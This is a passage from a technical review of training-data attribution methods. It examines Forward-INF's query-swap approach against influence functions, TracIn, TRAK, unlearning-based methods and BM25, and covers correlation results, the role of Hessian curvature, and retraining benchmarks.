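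| Experiment | Correlation | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single examples | Pearson | 0.9975 | 0.9939 | 0.9673 |
| Logistic regression, single examples | Spearman (rank) | 0.9027 | 0.7274 | 0.8069 |
| Convolutional network, groups | Pearson | 0.9640 | 0.9752 | 0.8551 |
| Convolutional network, groups | Spearman (rank) | 0.9907 | 0.9915 | 0.8848 |

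Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their order. For logistic regression, the rank correlations are clearly lower than the Pearson correlations. Ko and colleagues explain that many training examples have nearly the same small influence, so tiny differences change their ranks. The lower rank correlations matter little for finding a few highly influential examples, since large values dominate the Pearson correlation, but they matter more for ranking a whole training set, which a rank-based test such as the LDS rewards.

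Logistic regression is also the case where theory gives the strongest reason to expect a good approximation, because a strictly convex model trained to its minimum meets the assumptions of the proof. The results confirm this. The convolutional network is more representative of the models people want to audit, and its results on CIFAR-10 are less stable.

With only 50 test images, the Pearson correlation on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.69, so a linear fit on one measure explains about half of the variation in the other. With 100 test images, the correlation was 0.84. It also changed with label noise: it was 0.75 when 20% of the training labels were wrong, 0.97 at 30%, and 0.86 at 50%. Ko and colleagues add that training for a different number of epochs, or passes through the data, could raise the CIFAR-10 correlation to 0.90.

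The main CIFAR-10 figure is also uncertain, because the paper's main table gives 0.8551 but the caption of the plot showing the same result gives 0.8851. They differ by one digit, so one is probably a typing error. The appendix also gives identical CIFAR-10 correlations, to four decimal places, for 500 and 1,000 test images, although the MNIST figures for those sizes differ. These uncertainties don't change the overall finding of a strong but imperfect correlation.

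### Could the wrong labels explain the agreement?

The group experiment has a more serious problem, which Ko and colleagues do not discuss. They used wrong labels to make each group's influence large enough to measure, but the share of wrong labels directly affects both measures. This could make the two correlate even if influence were not otherwise symmetric.

If every label in a group is wrong, removing the group should improve the network's predictions on correctly labelled test images, so its train-to-test influence is positive (harmful). Adding those test images to training should make the network less likely to predict the group's wrong labels, so its test-to-train influence is positive too. A group with no wrong labels should have a negative influence in both directions. The two measures would then rise together across the 30 groups, regardless of the connections between particular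 images.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose each measure equals a group's share of wrong labels, from 0 to 1, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 30 groups with evenly spaced shares, the expected correlation between the measures is about 0.90. A correlation of this size shows that both measures can distinguish clean groups from mislabelled ones, which is useful for cleaning data. It doesn't show that they would rank equally clean groups in the same order. Testing that would require groups with the same share of wrong labels, but every group in this experiment has a different share.

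Isonuma and Titov's experiments avoid the problem because their groups differ in content rather than in label noise. They pretrained a language model with 125 million parameters on eight collections of text, including books, news and Wikipedia, and then retrained it without each collection in turn to find its true influence on three sets of test texts. They compared these results with two estimates, one from unlearning each training collection and measuring the loss on the test texts, and the other from unlearning the test texts and measuring the loss on each collection. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with retraining when all eight collections were the same size.

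| Test texts | Unlearn the training collection | Unlearn the test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Gender-biased sentences | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| False answers to questions | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Unlearning the test texts did about as well as unlearning the training data on two of the three sets and better on the third. When the collections had different sizes, unlearning the test texts did worse on the biased sentences, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.52. Isonuma and Titov warn that eight collections are too few for a statistically significant correlation, so they averaged the results over subsets of the test texts. These experiments support unlearning the test texts as a practical shortcut, but the correlations are much lower than those in the experiment with wrong labels.

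The agreement between the two directions also depends on how the unlearning is done. Isonuma and Titov prefer few steps and large batches, and their tests support this. Unlearning the test texts one at a time performed poorly throughout. With a batch of 256, the correlation between its estimates and retraining rose over the first few passes and then gradually declined, while unlearning the training data stayed accurate.

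### The missing curvature

Even if the two directions agreed perfectly, Forward-INF could still give the wrong ranking, because its short update leaves out the inverse Hessian in the symmetry proof. Ko and colleagues derive the update by treating the curvature as negligible near the trained parameters, but the algebra shows that it isn't.

Let δ be a small move away from the trained parameters. If training has reached a minimum, adding the query with weight ε changes the total loss at the new position by approximately:

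½ δᵀHδ + ε δ · ∇L(q)

The curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, is the increase in loss on the existing training data. The query term, ε δ · ∇L(q), is the change in the weighted loss on the query. Ko and colleagues drop the curvature term because it depends on the square of a small move, δ. But the query term multiplies δ by the small weight ε, and the best δ is itself proportional to ε. Both terms are therefore proportional to ε², so neither is negligible compared with the other.

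Suppose there is one parameter, the curvature is 10, the query's gradient is 1 and ε is 0.01. The best move is −0.001, where the query term is −0.000010 and the curvature term is +0.000005. In this approximation, the curvature term at the best move is always half the size of the query term, however small ε is. Without the curvature term there is no best move, because the expression keeps falling as the parameters move further against the query's gradient. The user then has to set a stopping point by choosing the number and size of the steps.

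Leaving out the curvature can reverse a ranking, as the two-parameter example showed. If the training loss has a curvature of 1 in the first parameter and 10 in the second, the plain product of gradients still scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.5, but influence functions score A at 1.0 and B at only 0.15.

Both sets of scores are symmetric. Swapping the query and the training example leaves A at 1.0 and B at 1.5 without the Hessian, and A at 1.0 and B at 0.15 with it. Symmetry therefore can't be used to distinguish a good estimator from a bad one.

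Researchers still disagree about how much this matters for real networks. Hong (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, compared approximations to the Hessian in a controlled classification task and found that better ones consistently gave better influence scores. *Under the Influence* (2026) treats comparing gradients directly as equivalent to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which assumes equal curvature in every direction, and suggests that this is not as poor a choice as it seems.

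Isonuma and Titov's results suggest that some kind of correction helps. When they used plain gradient ascent, as Forward-INF does, both directions of unlearning had slightly negative correlations with retraining on the toxic texts. With Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the step for each parameter, the correlations were 0.42 for unlearning the training data and 0.38 for unlearning the test texts. This rescaling can act as a rough substitute for a curvature correction. However, they used the same nominal step size for every algorithm, and plain ascent usually moves the parameters much less than Adam does at the same setting, so it may have failed partly because its steps were too small.

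Ko and colleagues' own check of the short update against test-to-train retraining gave more favourable results, with Pearson correlations from 0.905 to 0.995 across the three image datasets. Omitting curvature evidently did little harm there, although the groups again differed in their share of wrong labels.

Another limitation of this check is that it compares Forward-INF with test-to-train influence, while the user wants train-to-test influence. Ko and colleagues do not report the correlation between Forward-INF and train-to-test influence, but their other results limit what it could be. With 50 test images from CIFAR-10, Forward-INF had a correlation of 0.905 with test-to-train influence, and test-to-train influence had a correlation of 0.69 with train-to-test influence. If both figures describe the same groups and training runs, the unreported correlation is between about 0.32 and 0.93.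 With 500 test images, the corresponding range is 0.76 to 0.93.

### Attribution from the final model alone

So far, the standard for judging an estimate has been a model retrained without the training example. Someone who downloads a finished model often can't retrain it, because the developer hasn't released the training procedure or because retraining would take too much computation. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) proposes a different standard for this case. The paper assumes access to the final model and the training data but not to the training procedure or earlier checkpoints.

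They argue that an investigator in this position can't go back in time to find out what an example contributed to the model. The investigator can measure how sensitive the finished model is to that example, by training it further:

1. Start from the final model and train it a little more on the full training set.
2. Start again from the same final model and train it by the same amount without z.
3. Subtract the query's loss in step 1 from its loss in step 2.
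4. Repeat with the training examples in different random orders, and average the results.

Step 1 is necessary because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so further training changes the model even when the data stay the same. Subtracting that change isolates the effect of z. The procedure takes a lot of computation. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and measuring the effect of 50 training examples with 100 random orders took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor.

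Wei and colleagues show that the usual gradient methods all approximate this procedure. If the loss is treated as linear near the final model, the effect of leaving out z is proportional to the dot product of gradients. Including the curvature gives an influence function. They then compare eight methods with further training on four sets of tabular data, CIFAR-10 and the film reviews.

The plain gradient product was among the best methods after a little further training, but it usually became less accurate as training continued. The main influence-function methods kept their accuracy for longer but never matched the plain product's best accuracy. This is somewhat surprising because studies that evaluate methods by retraining generally find that influence functions perform better.

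The two-parameter example suggests why. Suppose the query is added to the training set with a small weight and the model then trains on all the data in very small steps. At first the parameters move along the query's gradient, as in Forward-INF. As they move, the gradients of the other training examples begin to oppose the movement, soonest in the parameter with the higher curvature. The table shows the size of the resulting change in the loss on A and B, divided by the query's weight. The amount of training is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

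| Amount of further training | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.150 |
| Until the parameters stop moving | 1.000 | 0.150 |

B leads at the start, as the plain product predicts, but A leads by a wide margin at the end, as the influence function predicts. Leaving out the curvature therefore causes a small error when estimating the effect of a little more training, but a large one when estimating the result of full training.

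Wei and colleagues did not test Forward-INF, and they regard methods that train on the query as quite different from their own procedure, which trains on the training data. But a single small ascent step on the query gives almost the same scores as the plain gradient product, so their results are a reasonable guide to how Forward-INF would perform. The results are discouraging for larger models. On CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, every method matched further training much less closely than on the tabular data, and Wei and colleagues concede that the scores there may not be similar at all.

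They also compared the gradient methods with leave-one-out retraining from scratch, using small networks trained on two of the tabular datasets. The methods' scores were nearly uncorrelated with the retraining results. Random variation between training runs may account for some of this, since a single example has little effect. But sensitivity and contribution can also differ for a more basic reason. A model that has fully learned an example may hardly change when further training leaves that example out, even if it would never have learned the same thing without it.

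## What did the swapped method find when it was tested?

Ko and colleagues tried Forward-INF on five tasks: detecting test images that had leaked into the training set, finding training images that a network had memorised, tracing the output of an image generator, spotting wrong labels, and tracing facts in a language model. They wanted to show that one method could handle all five, not to beat the specialised tools for each. The results date from 2024, and the models are small by today's standards. The image generator, Stable Diffusion, has about 860 million parameters, and the image classifiers have at most a few tens of millions.

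In each task the researchers knew beforehand which training examples should rank highest, usually because they had added them to the training data, so success was easy to score. But a method can often find such examples without estimating influence, for instance because two images look alike. A high score therefore means less when a simpler method could also get it.

### Finding copies

A model's test results look better than they should if some of the test examples are also in its training set. To imitate this leakage, Ko and colleagues used training images as queries, so each query had an exact copy in the training set. They counted how often each method ranked that copy first.

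| Method | CIFAR-10: copy ranked first | Minutes per query | CIFAR-100: copy ranked first | Minutes per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-INF | 100% | 0.3 | 95% | 1.5 |
| Influence functions, depth 100 | 30% | 10 | 0% | 38 |
| Influence functions, depth 1,000 | 45% | 15 | 0% | 92 |
| Influence functions, depth 10,000 | 0% | 72 | 0% | 570 |
| TracIn, 1 checkpoint | 2% | 12 | 6% | 43 |
| TracIn, 3 checkpoints | 6% | 36 | 9% | 130 |
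| TracIn, 5 checkpoints | 6% | 60 | 10% | 215 |

The depth is the number of rounds of computation used to approximate the inverse Hessian. More rounds should improve the approximation, but in large networks the errors can build up. Ko and colleagues give this as the reason for the failure at depth 10,000. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, Forward-INF ranked the copy first 88% of the time, while influence functions with a depth of 100 never did.

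On CIFAR-10, Forward-INF was 40 times as fast as TracIn with one checkpoint. The extra work of computing gradients explains at most a factor of about 11, and slow code for computing the separate gradients may explain the rest.

Ko and colleagues used only 20 randomly chosen test images because the older methods were so slow, and a perfect score on 20 images is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. Some of the figures, such as TracIn's 2% and the 88% on ImageNet-100, can't come from a single set of 20 images, so they must reflect a different number of images or several runs. Ko and colleagues also tuned the ascent steps on the same kind of task. Neither the small sample nor the tuning is enough to explain the gap between the methods.

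A more serious objection is that TracIn lacked a standard correction for the long gradients that push other images above the copy. The correction divides every gradient by its length, which gives the copy the highest possible score because its gradient is identical to the query's. TracIn would then find exact copies by construction, whether or not its other scores measured influence. A program that compares pixels would find them too. The leakage test is therefore a useful check that the ascent steps are a suitable size, but poor evidence that Forward-INF can rank ordinary images by their effect on a prediction.

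The memorisation task involves no exact copies. In 2020, Feldman and Zhang trained many networks on different parts of CIFAR-100 to find pairs in which a network must memorise the training image to classify the test image correctly. Ko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network in the same way and checked whether Forward-INF ranked the same training image first, which it did in the pairs they show. This is the only one of the five tasks whose correct answers come from retraining, but they compared the pairs by eye and report no success rate. They also note that the pairs with the highest influence are near duplicates, so a search for similar-looking images might have found many of them.

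To test the image generator, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a photograph of an object, generated new pictures of that object, and used those pictures as queries. The photograph should have a large influence on them because the model had just trained on it. The researchers mixed it with images from the original training data, some with captions similar to the prompt and others picked at random. Forward-INF ranked the photograph first for all 20 objects tested, even among 20,000 candidates.

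Ko and colleagues ran no other attribution method on Stable Diffusion, because influence functions and TracIn need too much computation for a model that size. A visual search might also have found the photograph, since the generated picture shows the same kind of object. Most of the other high-ranking images resembled the generated picture or had similar captions, but the test has no right answer for them, so it can't show whether the second-ranked image belonged in second place.

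### Finding wrong labels

Ko and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of a set of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained ResNet-18 on the result, and ranked each image by its influence on itself. They report that the first 300 images in Forward-INF's ranking included over 80% of the mislabelled ones. With influence functions, they had to check 75% of the dataset to find that many, which is hardly better than checking the images in random order.

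These numbers don't quite fit together. If 20% of the 2,000 images had wrong labels, there were 400 errors, and 80% of 400 is 320, which is more than the 300 images checked. The claim can still be true if some of the random labels happened to be correct. With ten classes, about 360 labels would be wrong, and the ranking would have to be nearly perfect, with at least 288 of the first 300 images mislabeled.

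Forward-INF would be useful for cleaning data even if the figure were somewhat lower. But a simpler signal, such as how high each image's loss stays during training, might reveal many of the same errors, and the published accuracy comparison covers only influence functions.

If each image is a separate query, ranking images by their influence on themselves also requires gradients for every training image, which the method was meant to avoid. The paper's notation suggests that Ko and colleagues instead unlearned the whole training set together.

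### Tracing facts in a language model

The last task uses FTRACE, a benchmark that Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. FTRACE has about 1.5 million training examples, each a Wikipedia sentence with a name blanked out for the model to fill in. It also has about 31,000 queries about facts in those sentences. For each query, the right answers are the sentences that state the same fact.

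The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average, across queries, of one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. If the first correct sentence ranks first for one query, second for another and tenth for a third, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53.

Ko and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on the FTRACE sentences and compared Forward-INF with TracIn. To make TracIn faster, they computed gradients for only one layer.

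| | Forward-INF | TracIn, one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| MRR, 15,000 candidates | 0.2101 | 0.1658 |
| MRR, 20,000 candidates | 0.1927 | 0.1532 |
| MRR, 15,000 candidates, paraphrased | 0.2031 | 0.1868 |
| Number inspected per minute (original wording) | 1,306 | 308 |

The paper labels the last row as queries per minute, but the row probably counts candidate sentences per minute, because scoring 1,306 queries against 15,000 candidates each would take nearly 20 million forward passes a minute.

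Ko and colleagues gave both methods a time limit, arguing that a commercial product can't keep its users waiting. When time runs out, some candidates have no score, so a method may get a low MRR only because it is slow. TracIn inspected less than a quarter as many candidates per minute as Forward-INF, yet its MRR was almost four fifths as high. TracIn might have had the higher MRR if both methods had had enough time to finish.

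Forward-INF's lead was also small in the paraphrased test. TracIn's MRR was higher there than with the original wording, perhaps partly because it ran about 29% faster. A gap of 0.02 between two methods is therefore weak evidence about which one ranks sentences better.

### Why word search is a strong rival

BM25, a standard ranking formula for text search, gets some of the best results on FTRACE without using the model. It looks for words that a training sentence shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. For example, in a query about the audience of a company called Alloy Digital, "Alloy" counts for much more than "million".

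Akyürek and colleagues found that BM25 had an MRR of 0.78, compared with 0.49 for TracIn on the fine-tuned mT5 and 0.62 on the original model. They had carefully tuned TracIn, including by dividing gradients by their length, but had not tuned BM25. TracIn's task was also easier, because it ranked only a few hundred candidates that always included every correct sentence, while BM25 searched the whole collection.

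*FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) instead used a fixed pool of 10,000 FTRACE sentences and measured the F1 score, which is high only when a method finds most of the correct sentences and few wrong ones. BM25 scored 0.40 and TracIn 0.02. Ko and colleagues give no MRR for BM25, and their queries and candidates differ from those in the other studies, but 0.21 is far below 0.78.

Akyürek and colleagues suggest two reasons for BM25's success. One is that the queries and the correct sentences share many words, especially names. The other is that mT5's original training data already included Wikipedia. If the model could already predict a fact before fine-tuning, its gradient on that fact is close to zero, and it didn't learn the fact from the fine-tuning sentence that states it. To reduce this effect, which they call saturation, they kept only queries that the model got wrong before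 fine-tuning and right afterwards.

They then built a second dataset from invented facts, which the model couldn't have known, about entities with names such as "entity-3300". Each entity appeared under several names, some with Roman numerals, to reduce the overlap in wording. TracIn's MRR rose to a perfect 1.00, while BM25 reached 0.88. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, reports a similar reversal, with attribution methods consistently beating BM25 after the answers were corrupted in a systematic way that broke the overlap.

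BM25 also has weaknesses on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues found that its accuracy fell sharply when they paraphrased the queries. It also doesn't distinguish between sentences that support a claim and sentences that contradict it. For the claim that Alloy Digital reached more than 100 million visitors a month, its second result put the figure at over 95 million, and its third was about a franchise that had sold 26 million units.

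Ko and colleagues instead defend Forward-INF on the grounds that BM25 returns the same sentences whatever model is being studied, so it can't explain why a particular model gives a wrong answer. In their example, the model has a high loss on a query, and Forward-INF's top result is a training sentence that has "France" as its answer but a different meaning from the query. They suggest that such sentences confuse the model.

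The general point is right, but the example is weak support for it, because a sentence can rank highly just because it has the same missing word. Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Forward-INF, describe this pattern in TracIn as a failure. When the missing word was "Maryland", TracIn's second result was a list of states where something is found, with "Maryland" blanked out. Only retraining without a sentence would show whether it had affected the model's answer.

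Someone who only wants to see where a passage might have come from can search the training text instead of estimating influence. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues built a system that searches trillions of tokens for exact matches with a model's output and returns results in real time.

### Stating a fact and influencing a prediction

FTRACE measures how well a method finds sentences that state a fact, but influence is about which sentences change the model's prediction. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues measured both in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), using an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. They compared BM25 with TrackStar, their own gradient method, on 5,415 facts.

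One test retrieved the ten highest-ranked texts for each fact and used mean reciprocal rank (MRR) to measure how well each method found texts that state the fact. Another test then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved text and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

| Texts | MRR, Wikipedia sentences | Change in probability | MRR, full training set | Change in probability |
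|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten from BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Top ten from TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 was better at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding texts that made the model more likely to answer correctly. Even the sentences labelled as stating the fact had less of this effect than the texts TrackStar found.

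Many of TrackStar's top texts offered indirect clues. For a question about one man's native language, the first result said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the first result was about a different man called Alemayehu. The name alone suggests Ethiopia, and the correct answer was Addis Ababa. Other results were irrelevant, such as a podcast page for a question about Cadillac. TrackStar's top texts were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained on more text.

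The extra training step favors gradient methods, because its effect is roughly the product of gradients that they estimate. As with other kinds of further training, the results are also better evidence about which texts would still change the finished model than about which texts it learned the fact from.

Chang and colleagues also show that results from a small set of candidates can be misleading. Their version of TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 when each query came with 300 wrong candidates, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Forward-INF's MRR fell by 8% between 15,000 and 20,000 candidates, but two measurements are too few to predict its MRR with millions.

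Berdoz and colleagues, whose method uses the same swap as Forward-INF, compared it with BM25 using the extra training step. On a small model of Wikipedia text, training on BM25's top result changed the query's probability by 159% on average, compared with 134% for their method's. Their method produced the larger change when they trained on three or more texts. On literary text from Project Gutenberg, where style matters more than names, their method's top 20 texts changed the probability by 471%, compared with 104% for BM25's. These figures count changes in either direction, so a text that makes the query less likely can also score well.

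They then retrained the Gutenberg model without the top-ranked texts. Removing 20, 50 or 100 texts chosen by their method raised the loss on the queries more than removing the same number chosen by BM25 or TrackStar. This is the most direct evidence so far that the swap can find influential texts a word search misses, but it comes from only four queries and a model trained on two million tokens.

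*Under the Influence* used retraining to separate the two ideas more carefully. It removed every sentence containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. It then looked for test cases that the full model got right and the second model got wrong, which confirms that the missing sentences mattered. Three gradient methods ranked the full training data, or a large sample of it, for those cases. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

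This need not be a fault in the methods, because models can learn from indirect evidence. *Under the Influence* cites Misra and Mahowald (2024), who removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training data. The model still learned to handle such phrases, apparently from related ones that remained.

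## Which other methods use the same swap, and what do they correct?

Several other methods alter a trained model on the query and look for training examples whose loss has changed. They differ from Forward-INF mainly in how they update the model. Forward-INF uses plain gradient ascent, with no correction for curvature. In retraining tests on an image generator, this kind of update identified influential images no better than chance, while an update corrected for curvature did about as well as the best gradient method.

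### Unlearning a generated image

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) ran the tests on image generators in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*. Their query is a generated image and its prompt. The generator is a diffusion model, which learns by predicting the random noise added to training images. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many noise levels.

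Wang and colleagues want the model to get worse at the query while staying good at everything else. They therefore look for parameters θ that minimise:

−L(q; θ) + (sum of the losses on all n training examples)

Computing the sum takes a pass over the whole training set at every step, so they replace it with an approximation that holds near the original parameters θ₀ (leaving out a constant):

−L(q; θ) + (n/2) (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀)

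F is the Fisher information matrix. Its entry for two parameters is the product of their slopes, averaged over the training set. F is close to the Hessian for a well-fitted model whose loss is a negative log-probability, and it is a standard approximation to the Hessian for diffusion models. The full matrix is too large to store, so Wang and colleagues keep only its diagonal, the average squared slope for each parameter. Researchers developed this penalty, called elastic weight consolidation, to stop networks forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones.

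Applying Newton's method to this expression gives the update rule:

θ ← θ + (α/n) F⁻¹ ∇L(q; θ)

Plain gradient ascent would use ∇L(q; θ) alone. When F is diagonal, multiplying by F⁻¹ divides each entry of the gradient by that parameter's average squared gradient over the training data, so parameters that strongly affect the loss on much of that data move less.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the query's gradient is (1, 1), and the diagonal of F is 1 and 100. A plain step of 0.01 in each parameter raises the query's loss by about 0.02 and the average training loss by about 0.005. The corrected step moves the first parameter 100 times as far as the second. If it is scaled to raise the query's loss by the same 0.02, it raises the average training loss by 0.0002, about a twenty-fifth as much as the plain step does.

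Like any Newton step, this one accounts for the curvature that plain gradient ascent leaves out. After one small step, the changes in the training losses approximately match the estimates from an influence function with F in place of the Hessian. In practice, Wang and colleagues take larger steps and measure the loss directly, so their scores can differ from those estimates.

F is an average over training gradients, so the method still needs backward passes on the training set. Wang and colleagues computed about 590,000 gradients, equivalent to going through their training set five times. But they did this only once, because the same F works for every query. The diagonal of F takes no more space than the model.

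They also update only a small part of the network, the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to the picture. The key matrices help determine which parts of the picture match each word, and the value matrices determine how those parts change.

To check for damage, Wang and colleagues unlearned 40 generated pictures, one at a time, and had each altered model redraw its target and 99 pictures of other subjects. The full method changed the targets by 0.093 (mean squared pixel difference) and the other pictures by 0.022. Plain ascent changed the targets less, by 0.081, and the others more, by 0.033. When the corrected step updated all the weights, the other pictures changed by 0.039, more than with plain ascent, although the corrected step did better on a measure of similarity in content. The choice of layers therefore seems to provide much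 of the protection.

### Retraining without the top-ranked images

Wang and colleagues tested their rankings on an image generator trained on MSCOCO, a set of 118,287 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 top-ranked training images, retrained the generator from scratch, and measured how much its loss on the picture rose. Each retraining took about 16 hours, and the MSCOCO experiments took about 77,000 hours of processor time in total. The table gives the average rise in loss, multiplied by 1,000.

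| How the removed images were chosen | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Plain ascent, one step | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Corrected step, all weights | 5.5 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Corrected step, key and value matrices | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

Removing random images raised the loss by 3.5 no matter how many were removed, so this part of the increase must come from retraining itself. A retrained model probably fits images the original model generated slightly less well. Only an increase beyond 3.5 is evidence that a method found influential images.

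By that measure, the corrected step clearly beat visual similarity but roughly tied with D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models. Their scores differed by 0.2, about the size of the standard errors. D-TRAK did better on a second test, in which the retrained models redrew the picture from the same starting noise. With 4,000 images removed, the redrawn picture differed from the original by 0.078 for D-TRAK and 0.061 for the corrected step.

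Removing the 500 images that the corrected step ranked highest (0.42% of the training set) raised the loss as much as removing about 57,500 random images (nearly half the set).

Plain ascent's failure is the strongest evidence so far that leaving out curvature matters. Wang and colleagues tuned each version for its best performance, and ten smaller steps worked no better than a single step. Forward-INF did find a photograph in Stable Diffusion using plain ascent, but the model had just trained on it. Finding hundreds of ordinary training images, each with a small effect, is much harder.

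Wang and colleagues also tested 20 fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, hiding the images used for fine-tuning among 100,000 others. Their method performed as well as image features trained for this task when the fine-tuning images showed objects, and better when they showed an artist's style. A single step was enough on MSCOCO, but 100 steps worked much better than one on these models, so settings that suit one model may fail on another.

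### Unlearning whole datasets

Isonuma and Titov propose two methods for language models. UnTrac unlearns a training dataset, while UnTrac-Inv makes the swap and unlearns the test texts.

Which method is faster depends on the number of training and test datasets. With a 125-million-parameter model, UnTrac took about four hours for each training dataset. UnTrac-Inv took about 30 minutes for each test dataset, plus the time to run the training data through the altered model. With eight training datasets and three test datasets, the unlearning takes 32 hours for UnTrac and an hour and a half for UnTrac-Inv. UnTrac is better with few training datasets and many queries, because a model that has unlearned one training dataset can be tested on any number of queries. UnTrac is impractical for scoring a million documents, since each would need its own unlearning run.

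Isonuma and Titov compare both methods with leave-dataset-out training, which retrains the model without one dataset. They keep the number of training steps the same, so the model trains more on the remaining datasets. Otherwise, a large dataset would look influential merely because removing it shortened training.

When the training datasets had different sizes, the estimates for toxic texts had a correlation with retraining of 0.40 for UnTrac and 0.39 for UnTrac-Inv. The correlations for five gradient-based estimates ranged from −0.34 to 0.07. But Isonuma and Titov had chosen their methods' settings on the toxic texts, so this result probably overstates how well they work. On gender-biased sentences, an influence function did better than either method, with a correlation of 0.58.

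UnTrac-Inv's performance also depends on the type of correlation used. With equal-sized datasets and toxic texts, its Pearson correlation was 0.37, but its rank correlation was only 0.12, below TracIn's 0.34. UnTrac scored 0.42 on both. UnTrac-Inv may therefore detect one or two very influential datasets without ranking the others correctly.

Isonuma and Titov also tested whether unlearning merely makes a model forget how to format its answers. They fine-tuned T5-XL, a language model with three billion parameters, on four small datasets. Two contained a task similar to the test task, such as finding the next number, and two contained an unrelated task. Within each pair, one dataset used the test's answer format and the other did not. Retraining showed that the task mattered more than the format, and both UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv gave the two similar-task datasets the highest scores. So did the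 cosine similarity between gradients, a much simpler method, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer unlearning.

Both versions rely on the training algorithm to rescale the steps, which works less predictably than computing a Fisher matrix. RMSProp rescales them much as Adam does, but with RMSProp, UnTrac-Inv had a correlation of −0.23 on toxic texts. Isonuma and Titov suspect that Adam does better because it also averages the gradients over several steps, which reduces noise.

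### Moving the model in both directions

Berdoz and colleagues make two copies of a language model. They take ten ascent steps on the query with one copy and ten descent steps with the other, using the diagonal Fisher correction for both. The score of a training text is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

The benefit of taking the difference follows from a short calculation. Let f(α) be the loss on a training text z after ten ascent steps of size α. A descent step is an ascent step with a negative size, so the loss after ten descent steps is f(−α). If the losses are smooth enough to write as a power series, then:

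f(α) = c₀ + c₁α + c₂α² + c₃α³ + …

f(−α) = c₀ − c₁α + c₂α² − c₃α³ + …

f(α) − f(−α) = 2c₁α + 2c₃α³ + …

The constant c₀, which is the loss under the original model, cancels, so this method doesn't need a pass through that model. The c₁ term is the gradient product with the Fisher correction, which is the quantity that influence functions estimate. All the even powers of α cancel, however many steps the two copies take. With ascent alone, the leading error comes from c₂α², which includes the curvature of the loss on z. Taking the difference leaves a leading error proportional to α³, which is much smaller for a small step.

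In the earlier two-parameter example, the loss on A has a slope of 1 but curves upwards, and the loss on B rises in a straight line with a slope of 1.5.

| Training example | Change after a step of 0.1 up | Change after a step of 0.1 down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| B | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.30 |

Ascent alone ranks A first because of its curvature. The difference ranks B first, as a very small step would.

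Cancelling the α² term can also remove something useful. Ascent makes the query's gradient grow, which probably helps Forward-INF find exact duplicates, and this growth first appears in that term. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether the difference gives better rankings. The difference did better than ascent alone in the earlier comparison on Wikipedia texts, which suggests that it does. Berdoz and colleagues explain the gain differently. They note that generated texts vary in how likely they are under the model, and argue that ascent and descent capture complementary information.

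Taking the absolute value discards the sign of the influence, so a text that made the output more likely can rank beside one that made it less likely. An investigator who wants only texts that made the output more likely has to look at the signed difference.

The same comparison works for single words. For a generated sentence about ancient Rome, the largest changes in the top-ranked text were in the phrase "centered on the city of Rome", which also appeared in the generated sentence. Berdoz and colleagues caution that they haven't shown such words caused the output.

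### The tail-patch score

Berdoz and colleagues use the tail-patch score to compare rankings, a measure Chang and colleagues introduced for tracing facts. Chang and colleagues train the model for one extra step on each top-ranked text separately, then average the resulting changes in the probability of the correct answer.

A sensible ranking should score highest when we count only its first few texts. On Wikipedia, TrackStar scored 1.90% for the top sentence alone and averaged 0.90% over the top ten.

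Later papers changed the definition. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) takes one step on a batch of 128 top-ranked texts and measures the change in log-probability. Berdoz and colleagues also take one step on all the chosen texts together, but they divide the change in probability by the original probability and ignore the sign of the result. The table shows how each version scores the same two changes.

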